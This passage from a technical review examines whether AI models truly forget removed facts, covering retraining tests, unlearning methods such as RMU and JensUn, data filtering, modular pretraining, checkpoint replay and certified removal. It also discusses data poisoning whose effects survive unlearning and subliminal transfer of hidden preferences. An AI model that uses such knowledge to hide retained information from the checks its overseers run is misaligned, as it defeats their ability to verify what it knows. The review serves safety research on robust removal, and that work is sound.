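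Such high rates could mean that training made the models worse at everything, rather than that the damage follows links between facts. As a control, Zhang and colleagues included 50 factual questions unrelated to the update, its training data and its neighbourhood. Stable scores on these questions would rule out a general collapse, but the paper doesn't report the scores.

Other results in FACTPROP suggest that general damage plays a part. In the main comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate fell only from 94% at one link to 75% at five, which is a small drop if the damage travels along links. When Zhang and colleagues taught models 100 false facts from a standard benchmark at once, 90% of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers and 77% of Gemma's flipped on questions that shared no entity with the updates. On a second benchmark, the rates were 90% for Qwen3.5-9B and 9% for Gemma. Fine-tuning can therefore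 do great harm to unrelated knowledge, but FACTPROP doesn't yet separate damage that follows links from general damage.

### Disturbance and recoverable information

A flipped answer shows that training changed the model, but it may not show what the model learned. Disturbance is how much a belief changed. Recoverable information is how much someone could work out about the finding from the changed belief, and it can be small when disturbance is large, or large when disturbance is small.

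Suppose the system was 90% sure of the lock company's founding date, and that training on the laboratory's record lowers this to 60% whichever way the experiment came out. The change is large, but a reader can't infer the result from it. Now suppose that another unrelated belief moves from 0.500 to 0.503 after a positive result and to 0.497 after a negative one. These changes are too small to notice, but if chance differences between training runs are smaller still, a reader who knows the pattern can tell which result the laboratory got. The relevant quantity under the earlier definition is $I(N;Y)$, where $Y$ is the outcome of the experiment and $N$ is the system's answers to questions with no logical link to it.

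The studies so far mostly measured how much other answers were disturbed, rather than what the disturbance reveals about the new fact. The flip rate counts wrong answers without recording what they were, although a wrong answer can name the new fact, as "Latvia" did in Shi's tests. Priming can reveal part of the new fact. A reader who keeps seeing "vermilion" can guess that the model recently learned something about vermilion, but not that the text linked it with joy. The formula of Hu and colleagues gives some reason to expect the disturbance to carry information about the new fact, since each overlapping fact moves by a scaled copy of the inserted change. It doesn't show whether that copy is still recognizable in the model's answers.

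The closest existing test is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025), which studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, 20 of them on documents about false facts. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference between their hidden states over the first few words, and translated that difference into related words. An AI agent given these results and five questions to ask each model named the broad topic for 91% of the models. For 30%, it also scored at least four out of five, which for false facts required specific details. Without the results, an agent with 50 questions named the broad topic for 39% and scored at least four for 1%.

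A network's reaction to unrelated text can therefore reveal what it learned, at least to someone with a copy from before the training. Agents identified the topic far more often than the details. For H, an attacker who knew only the topic might still know which kind of mechanism to look at. However, the trace seems to come from training on a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than two points, the score for naming the topic alone. Some models also learned the false facts less well. A finding that enters through a large, varied dataset should therefore leave a much fainter trace of this kind.

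Research on subliminal learning shows that information can also pass through data that never mention it. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect still occurs between small models that share neither starting weights nor the order of their training data. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the second model often moved toward related preferences too, which would make a reader's inferences less precise.

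Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, come closest to showing that a model can carry information with no visible effect on its output. They identified the hidden preference of nearly every model trained this way from its weights alone, including preferences that never appeared in the images the model generated. But all these studies concern preferences, and the result of an experiment may spread through a network quite differently from a liking for cats. For a scientific AI that generates its own training data, the studies are still a reason to test data on other subjects, not just the examples that mention H.

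Researchers could measure recoverable information by turning Deeb and Roger's two worlds into an experiment. They would write two versions of a laboratory record that differ in one detail nobody could guess, such as which of two settings made the defence fail. They would then train 200 copies of a model, choosing the version for each copy by coin toss and varying the order of the training data. Next, they would ask every copy the same questions, none logically linked to the record, and store the full probabilities. Using 100 of the copies, they would train a classifier to tell from these answers which version a copy had seen, then test it on the other 100.

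Guessing would be right about half the time and would rarely exceed 60 out of 100. If the classifier is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the answers carry at least

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about the detail. That is 0.19 bits for a classifier that is right 75% of the time and 0.53 for one that is right 90% of the time. The flip rate on the same copies would measure the disturbance. Many flips together with a classifier at 50% would suggest damage that gives nothing away, though a better classifier might still find something. Applying the same test to the hidden states would show whether the network holds more than its answers reveal.

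Training 200 copies is manageable, since Sun and colleagues trained on 1,320 texts one at a time in each of ten conditions. Researchers could then apply an unlearning method to all 200 copies and run the classifier again. Any accuracy above chance would be evidence that a trace of the record remained, even if every copy had stopped answering questions about it.

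## Tests of what remains after a fact is removed

Researchers already look for leftover traces with the retraining test or one of its later variants, which need one model instead of 200. Deeb and Roger introduced the retraining test in 2024, along with their strict definition of removal.

### How the retraining test works

Suppose a developer applies an unlearning method to 785 facts, and the model stops answering questions about them. A tester trains the model on 628 of the facts, picked at random, and then asks about the other 157. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. Retraining on the 628 then can't teach the model the other 157. But if the method only trained the model to suppress facts of this sort, retraining should bring back the other 157 too. Any of them that return must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

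Older tests measured how quickly a model relearned the removed facts themselves. Fast relearning suggests that something was left, but there is no reliable baseline for how fast a model with nothing left would learn. Deeb and Roger's score avoids this problem because it concerns only facts that the retraining leaves out:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the same facts after the same retraining}}$$

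The experiments tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts while continuing to train it on other text. RMU disturbs the network's hidden states when the model processes text about the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from a range of subjects, and a version of the WMDP hazard questions with less overlap between questions. The model had learned all of these in pretraining.

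The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every one of these sets of facts, in versions where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other facts. Harsher unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other facts had fallen to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and a model with no knowledge would get a quarter of them right by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, recovering 88% of that means a score of about 53%. Measured from the guessing level of 25%, the model has still recovered about 79% of the original knowledge.

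A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that the facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The test therefore gives a minimum for how much remains.

For H, the test works better on the experimental details than on the bare conclusion, because a model can use other evidence to help it guess the conclusion. With eight settings that each have ten possible values, a tester could retrain the model on four settings and ask it for the other four. A model that kept no trace of the settings would get two or more of those four right by luck only about 5% of the time. With only four questions, though, the test would miss a weak trace.

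### Facts learned early and facts learned late

Deeb and Roger also tested facts learned after pretraining, which is when a new laboratory result would often reach a model. They fine-tuned the model on made-up names and birth years, then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but it stayed high with RMU.

A recovery rate below 35% may mean that almost nothing was left. When Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, it got at most 31% of the held-out ones right. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a model with no trace of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 32%.

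A further experiment shows that the test can find hidden facts from fine-tuning, at least in an artificial arrangement, which is evidence against the possibility that it just works badly on such facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half. The facts had to still be in the network, because the unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned them. After unlearning, the model got 35% of the unwanted birthdays right and 82% of the birthdays it was supposed to keep, so it was hiding particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Retraining quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

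Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easy to reverse. They tested one dataset of this kind and leave the question open. Some indirect support comes from Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. Their framework measures which texts an unlearning method affects inside the network. For every weight $\theta_i$ they calculate how strongly the model's prediction error $L$ on a set of texts responds to that weight:

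$$F_i = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2, \qquad \text{shift} = \frac{\lVert F^{\text{before}} - F^{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert F^{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

A large shift means the network now depends on different weights, or on the same weights to a different degree, when it processes those texts.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested twelve methods, including NPO, which trains a model away from its old answers. They first used NPO on hazardous biology and computer security, which Llama 3.1 had learned in pretraining. The shift was 6% on the hazardous texts and 12% on harmless texts from the same fields. When they used it on passages from novels that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the shift was 13% on those passages and 0.03% on other passages from the same fictional world. They attribute the difference to how the model stores knowledge, with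 pretraining spreading it through weights that many subjects share and fine-tuning changing a narrower region.

The unwanted and harmless passages from the novels relied most on largely different weights, so sparing the harmless ones may have been easy anyway. The shift also shows only where a method acts, and doesn't establish whether the knowledge is gone.

H seems more like the birthdays than the date of a famous event, because it is new, few documents report it, and the model learns it after most of its other knowledge. An operator who acts soon after the training run may therefore have a better chance than one would expect from the 88%.

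But the advantage probably shrinks with time. The famous dates appear in many documents and are connected to many other facts. The Scientist AI's synthetic data would similarly repeat H in many contexts, and training for consistency would tie it to A and other linked beliefs. H also becomes an early fact if the developers add the record to the dataset and train the next version from scratch, because the system then learns H alongside everything else.

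### When nothing comes back

If retraining brings back no facts, they may be gone, but the unlearning may also have never worked or may have wrecked the model. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 unlearned copies of Llama 3.1 on the same small amount of hazardous text. The table shows the results for the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, and for unrelated exam subjects before the retraining.

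| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining | Other subjects, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted texts, left the model guessing at everything, as the last column shows, even though it had the best results in the two biology columns. Retraining recovered barely anything after ATU because ATU had removed nothing. The other three methods cut the biology score and left most other knowledge alone, but retraining undid nearly all of their effect.

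These retraining texts came from the material that the methods had targeted, so the design is less strict than Deeb and Roger's. But a small sample of documents could hardly contain the answers to more than 3,000 questions on biology and computer security, so most of the knowledge that returned was probably still in the model before retraining.

A large change inside the network also doesn't show that a method worked. Across the 11 models, a bigger shift on the hazardous texts went with a bigger recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). Part of this correlation is trivial, because there is nothing to recover if a method changed nothing. But the models that shifted a lot on the hazardous texts and little elsewhere, which is the desired pattern, recovered 6 to 30 percentage points.

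The same method's effect can also vary greatly between models. On the larger Qwen3-32B, ten of the twelve methods left the biology score at about 83%, slightly above the original 82%. An operator can't assume that a method with good published results on one model will have any effect on another.

Retraining also improved the model's general performance in biology, which makes the results harder to interpret. RMU had lowered Llama 3.1's score on a small set of harmless biology questions from 78% to 60%, and retraining on the hazardous texts raised it to 78% again. Some of the hazardous answers may therefore have come back because the model could again work them out from ordinary biology, not because a trace of them had remained. Separating the two would require giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the hazardous material, and the study had no such model. Deeb and Roger's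 birthday test avoids this problem because a model can't work out a random birth year from other knowledge.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether the model also loses other knowledge and whether retraining restores what it lost. Their simplest experiment tried to remove one set of texts from the model Yi-6B. Its accuracy on those texts fell from 78.9% to between 58% and 78%, depending on the method and its strength. After retraining, it was between 75% and 79%. This is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the methods had not removed much and the retraining used the removed texts themselves, so the model may simply have learned them again.

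Xu and colleagues also ran experiments with many removals in a row. With some methods, the model's performance collapsed on everything, and retraining then restored it. They tried other ways to revive the collapsed models, including adversarial prompts, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision, but none worked. An operator who tested only with prompts would have found no sign of the removed material and might have declared the removal complete.

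They also compared different kinds of retraining data. The removed texts restored performance fastest, while texts the model was supposed to keep and texts on unrelated subjects restored it more slowly. Recovery through unrelated text is stronger evidence of a trace, because that text doesn't contain the answers. Permanently removing the target without harming anything else was very difficult, though Xu and colleagues found one case in which this seemed to have happened.

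### A method that held up better

The best evidence against the pessimistic results comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025). They tested their own method, JensUn, on facts learned in pretraining, which are harder to remove. The 100 questions cover five fairly obscure subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are names, dates and places, so guessing rarely works.

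JensUn trains the model to answer the unwanted questions with "No idea" and to answer related questions just as it did before. Other methods do this too, but JensUn measures the distance between the model's output $P$ and the desired output $Q$ differently, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

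$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon version has an upper limit. Gradient ascent maximizes an objective that has no upper limit, so the longer it runs, the more it damages the model.

The choice of divergence also affects how training starts. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea". The initial push on the model's outputs has size $2(1-q)$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $q$ is 0.001, the sizes are about 2 and 0.007. Nothing opposes this push at first, because the model's answers to the related questions are still exactly what they should be, so a strong push would damage the model before the training that protects it could counteract it. JensUn's initial push is small, which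 keeps the two kinds of training in balance.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the models on two sets of facts, neither of which included the removed answers. One set was general knowledge, and the other covered related subjects that the models were supposed to retain, such as the Moon landing or the destruction of Pompeii. The original Llama 3.2 model, with 3 billion parameters, could answer 76% of the 100 questions.

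| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on general knowledge | After retraining on related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Kullback–Leibler version | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The two JensUn rows are the most useful part of this table. Before retraining, the two versions could not be told apart by their answers, since one got no questions right and the other got one. Retraining on related subjects then brought back 23% in the version with the shorter unlearning and 3% in the other, so ending the unlearning as soon as the correct answers stopped would have been too early.

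In a harder test, closer to Deeb and Roger's design, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the removed facts about two of the five subjects and asked about the other three. Of 60 held-out questions, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model also knew 76% of these, it would have answered about 46, so roughly a fifth of the lost answers returned. That is far less than the 88% in Deeb and Roger's tests, although the two figures come from different models and kinds of question.

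Singh and colleagues also ran the test within one subject, because practice with the witch trials might not bring back hidden facts about the Krakatoa eruption. After removing 20 facts about Salem, they retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of them, and each time at most one of the remaining answers came back. These samples are small, however, and one answer out of ten is compatible with a true rate of more than 40%.

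The method's developers ran these tests themselves, on a small model. Even so, the results suggest that unlearning doesn't always just hide knowledge. They also show that how well a method holds up depends heavily on the retraining data. RMU looks fairly robust in the last table, where its score rose from 12% to 24%, but models treated with it recovered almost all the removed knowledge when Deeb and Roger, and later Ataee and Triantafillou, retrained them on part of the removed material.

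### How narrow the removal is

Asking a question differently is sometimes enough to find what is left, without retraining the model. Singh and colleagues asked the models every question in 15 other wordings, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. For RMU, this raised the share of supposedly forgotten facts that the model still knew by 43 percentage points compared with asking once. It also raised the original model's score by 31 points, so part of the increase comes from having more attempts.

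The same thing happens when the question changes as well as the wording. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of Llama 3, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method. They compared scores on the original WMDP questions with scores on new questions about the same and closely related topics. Scores fell most on the original questions and much less on questions about the same topic in another form. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts.

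That may go a little too far. A language model wrote the new questions from Wikipedia articles, and much of what Wikipedia has on a dangerous pathogen is ordinary biology that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone. A good score on those questions is therefore partly what the developers wanted. The size of the gap also depends on how one measures the distance between topics. Still, a developer who checks only the benchmark will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

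For H, the danger is that an operator removes the answer to "does this mechanism make the defence fail?" but leaves the answer to "why do defences of this kind fail?" A check would have to include questions about A, the rival explanations and old failures that H explains, and it should use wordings that the operator did not use during the removal. Singh and colleagues kept the removal and test wordings separate for this reason.

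Removal can be too narrow and too broad at once. After RMU, rewording a question could still recover some answers, yet Llama 3.1 lost more than a fifth of its points on harmless biology questions. JensUn did better, but it also affected some questions that it should have left alone. On average, 4% of the answers about related subjects were refusals or meaningless repetitions, ranging from 0.5% for space missions to 9% for subjects close to the Cod Wars. Such a pattern might even help an attacker, because if a scientific AI answers questions about most defences but answers "no idea" about one group, a reader can guess where something is missing.

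### Facts that researchers put in and then took out

Most of these experiments remove knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. Removing H is a different task, because H enters an existing model and affects it for a while before an operator tries to remove it. A few studies have followed this sequence.

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, which predates the priming study, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested how long an invented fact lasts when training continues on other material. They wrote five paragraphs of false, odd claims, each with a handful of unusual keywords and 200 rewordings, and mixed them into the fine-tuning of a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters. The model could still predict the keywords 10,000 training steps after it had last seen the paragraph. Ten presentations were enough for some of the keywords to last that long. Versions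 with the same keywords in sensible sentences, or with the words in random order, faded much sooner.

Waiting therefore does not remove a surprising finding. A dull one might fade on its own, but the test here measured whether the model could complete the paragraph, and a model may lose the wording of a record yet retain what follows from it.

To find where the memory was stored, Sun and colleagues also compared how the weights changed when the model learned one of the paragraphs with how they changed during the ordinary fine-tuning. The two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions (a cosine similarity of 0.003), while two successive rounds of training on the same paragraph changed the weights in nearly the same direction (0.88). Cancelling the largest 20% of the changes from the paragraph erased the memory, but cancelling the smallest 90% did not. This fits the idea that a fact learned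 late occupies a small and fairly separate part of the weights. But to erase a record this way, an operator would need to know which changes came from it, and normal training mixes them with all the others.

Their practical method works without that knowledge. At regular intervals during training, they kept only the largest of the recent weight changes and cancelled the rest. With 85% of the changes cancelled, the model had almost entirely lost the false paragraph and still did well on its main task.

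These facts did spread during the study. After learning that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, the model also used 79 for their running speed and for the distance they travel. However, the cancelling took place throughout training, so the paragraph's effects never had time to become established. The result is encouraging for anyone who filters a training run while it is under way, but we can't tell from it whether the same method would work on a model that learned the fact months ago and has used it ever since.

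Research on data poisoning is less encouraging. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues put corrupted examples into the training data of image classifiers and language models, then used several unlearning methods to try to remove exactly those examples. The effects of the corruption remained, even when the methods had a fairly large computing budget. Some of these attacks use corrupted examples to change how the model treats a different input, so the harm lies outside the examples that the operator deletes. Poisoning resembles a finding that has changed A in this respect, but attackers design the corrupted examples to have this effect, whereas a laboratory record has it only through what the model infers.

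Direct edits to the weights seem easier to undo. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef et al., 2025) showed that one can often identify the new answer an edit put in from the changed weights alone, and often reverse the edit without knowing what it was about. Both results are probably possible because an edit of this type makes one compact change to the network. But the model is not trained further between the edit and its reversal, so the new fact has no time to affect anything else through training.

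Deeb and Roger also taught a model strangers' birthdays and then removed them. Their test can't show what happens after a fact has spread, because nothing follows from a stranger's birth year. This limitation is built into the test, which gives clear answers only for facts that can't be inferred from one another, and such facts have few if any linked beliefs.

None of these studies removes a new fact after a model has drawn conclusions from it and stored them through further training. The encouraging results for late facts therefore apply best to the exact settings in the laboratory's record, which are as arbitrary as birthdays, and much less well to the conclusion that the mechanism works. If the system has learned A as a fact in its own right, a user could still infer H from A even if an operator removed H as thoroughly as Deeb and Roger removed the birthdays.

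## Methods that prevent the spread or make removal complete

A finding is easiest to remove before the system has learned anything from it. Operators could hold each new result outside the training data until someone reviews it, and keep the dangerous ones in a separate database. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for language models but does not test it. The provider would keep dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, in a database that the model could read only when responding to a trusted user.

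This would suit the Predictor, which keeps nothing from one question to the next. With the record of E in the context, it could put H at 0.49 and A at 0.44 for one trusted user without changing its weights, linked beliefs or shortcuts. Removing the finding would then mean deleting a database entry and its copies. However, the system can't use H in anyone else's research, and the method doesn't cover experiments that trusted users run after reading the record.

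A missing result can be informative. Suppose the operators hold back every positive result of this experiment and, for unrelated reasons, 5% of the negative ones. If the system knows that the experiment took place, a missing result is about nine times as likely if H is true as if it is false. That alone raises the probability of H from 0.05 to about 0.33. The operators would therefore have to hold back the plan for the experiment too.

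### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes a whole subject from the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after removing documents on dual-use biology. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training phase. Another used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

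The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they could not compare the answer options, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. They resisted relearning the removed subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much further training. But 300 million tokens is less than a tenth of a percent of the original training text, so an attacker with more text could probably recover more of the removed knowledge.

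Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts the network's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. No defence withstood further training combined with the abstract. This limit of filtering matters less for H while the record is private, because a user who can paste in the result already has it. The system could still help that user work out what follows from it.

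A filter that covers the subject can keep out the record, articles about it and most follow-up experiments, so no linked beliefs or shortcuts form from them. However, developers have to choose the subject before they know what an experiment will show, and the filter also removes harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a better trade-off from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also warns that very capable models might learn from the few samples that slip through, which could include a finding as short as H.

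### Confining the finding to removable weights

Developers can also let the system learn the dangerous material but control where in the network it goes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masking weight updates according to the data they come from. In the version by Shilov and colleagues, text labelled as hazardous updates only a small set of dedicated weights. Harmless text trains the rest of the network with the dedicated weights switched off, so the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can update all the weights. After training, the developers set the dedicated weights to zero.

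Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million for models trained without the filtered articles. Training on general knowledge was 6% slower.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each hazardous subject in its own module, which an operator can switch on for trusted users:

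$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers entering and leaving a layer. $E_1$ is the shared core, and the other $E_i$ are modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Each $m_i$ is 1 when $E_i$ is on and 0 when it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run produced five combinations of subjects, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each.

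When half of the training data had no labels, the modules removed the subject more completely than filtering did. Roland and colleagues found that the modules left as much skill at predicting text on the removed subject as an ordinary model would reach after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. This is probably because, once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly updates that module.

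A module for "defences of this kind" could hold H along with many of its consequences and shortcuts. But in the main experiment, about half of the training steps on hazardous text also updated the shared weights, so the core probably keeps a trace. Unlabelled synthetic examples that the system generates while the module is on could also teach the core about H. Each module learned from about 40 million tokens, and nobody knows whether a single laboratory record would stay inside one. Roland and colleagues add that clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful skills overlap heavily, and they did not test how later training affects it. The two remedies for priming also act during learning, but they leave the finding in the model.

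### Returning to a saved state

If the system has already learned H, the operator can go back to weights saved before the record arrived and repeat the later training without it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a method that logs each training step, then replays the steps without the deleted text. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a run without the text.

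How much training the operator has to repeat depends on where the records are in the run. If $k$ records lie at random points, the earliest is on average $1/(k+1)$ of the way through, so the operator has to repeat the remaining $k/(k+1)$. That is half the run for one record and 90% for nine. If a record arrives in the last 2% of the run, the operator has to repeat at most 2%, which is encouraging for removing a new laboratory result. This advantage disappears if developers shuffle the record into the data for the next version.

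Developers need to have kept the logs from the start. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require these logs. It uses saved earlier states of existing models, but it does not repeat the training exactly.

Another approach limits how much training one record can affect. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on the answer. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and its state is saved before each slice. To delete a record, the operator returns the affected model to the state saved before that record's slice and retrains it from there without the record.

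With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on a related task cut the loss to about two points, but that starting model must not have been trained on the deleted record.

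SISA would work poorly for a world model. Each model would see only a twentieth of the evidence, so none could learn that a result in one shard explains an old failure in another. Follow-up experiments also spread the finding across shards. If the record of E and twenty follow-ups fall into the 20 shards at random, the operator has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models to remove them all. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to delete, which would help if developers could predict which experiments belong together. Training on synthetic data from the combined system would still carry H from one shard into the others.

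### Certified removal

Some models allow a direct correction with a mathematical guarantee. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that the corrected model be almost indistinguishable from one that never had the record:

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{weights after removal are in } G)}{P(\text{weights after training without the record are in } G)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

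This must hold for every set $G$ of possible weights. Inspecting the weights can then change the odds that the record was ever in the training data by at most about 11% if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and not at all if $\epsilon$ is 0.

The method calculates where training would have ended without the record:

$$w^- = w^* + C^{-1}\Delta$$

$w^*$ is the trained weights, $\Delta$ is the record's pull on them, and $C$ describes how the error on the remaining data curves around $w^*$. The result is usually slightly off, and the direction of the error may reveal something about the record. Random noise added during the original training hides this error. Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model in which each weight is non-zero only if a particular record was in the data. If removal shrinks such a weight almost to zero, its non-zero value still shows that the record was there.

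The proof covers linear models whose error has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of removals. A deep network's error has many low points, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole network. It could cover a linear layer on top if the network beneath it never learned from the record. Removal is even easier in models that answer by looking up stored examples, because deleting an example removes its whole contribution.

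### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) distilled models after unlearning so that hidden knowledge would not pass to the student. In one experiment, they trained a small model that knew English and Korean to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The outputs became almost identical, but the first model still relearned Korean much faster than the second learned it. A randomly initialised network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

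This also worked when the student learned from an ordinary unlearned model, which is what an operator would have in practice. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues then started from a damaged copy of that model instead of a fresh network:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights it replaces. More damage requires more repair but leaves less hidden knowledge. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance to relearning achieved by retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power and needing labels for only 0.01% of the original data. These results come from small models made to unlearn Korean or multiplication and division. The method also helped on WMDP, though its effect depends on how good the unlearning was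 before distillation.

Distillation can remove information only if the original model's outputs do not show it, because the student learns from those outputs. If the operator resets H but leaves A at 0.44, the student learns that value, and a reader can still infer H from it. The operator therefore has to correct the linked beliefs before distilling. Subliminal Learning suggests that outputs on unrelated subjects might also carry information to the student.

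### When later data depend on the deleted record

All these methods aim to produce the model that developers would have gotten by training on the remaining data alone. That model is the right target only if the remaining data would have been the same without the deleted record.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem, in which people decide what to delete after seeing what a model reveals. Its example applies SISA to a dataset with two copies of every item. The system assigns the copies at random to three shards and trains a separate model on each shard. The majority vote is right when an item's two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If someone then deletes exactly the items the system gets right, every remaining item has both copies in one shard, and the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining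 would reassign the remaining copies at random and get about two thirds of the items right. SISA's guarantee fails because the deletions reveal the old random assignment.

Gupta and colleagues prove that differential privacy can restore such guarantees. Differential privacy adds noise so that published answers reveal little about the random choices made in training. The proven bounds are too weak for most realistic settings, although modest noise stopped their attacks on image classifiers. The result concerns how people choose deletions and doesn't cover new data that depend on the deleted record. But it applies to H if the operators delete the record because of an answer the system gave.

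Even full retraining can leave a deleted record recoverable. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an example in which the "model" is just the sum of its data. The data are −2, 2 and a secret number, either −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, people delete all the negative numbers, and otherwise they delete the positive ones. This always deletes the secret number, leaving only 2 if it was −1 and only −2 if it was 1. The new sum is exactly what retraining would give, yet anyone who knows the deletion rule can work out the secret from it. The paper also proves that partial calculations kept to speed up later deletions can leak a deleted record over many releases. For a scientific AI, this is another reason not to keep an old inference machine or Explainer.

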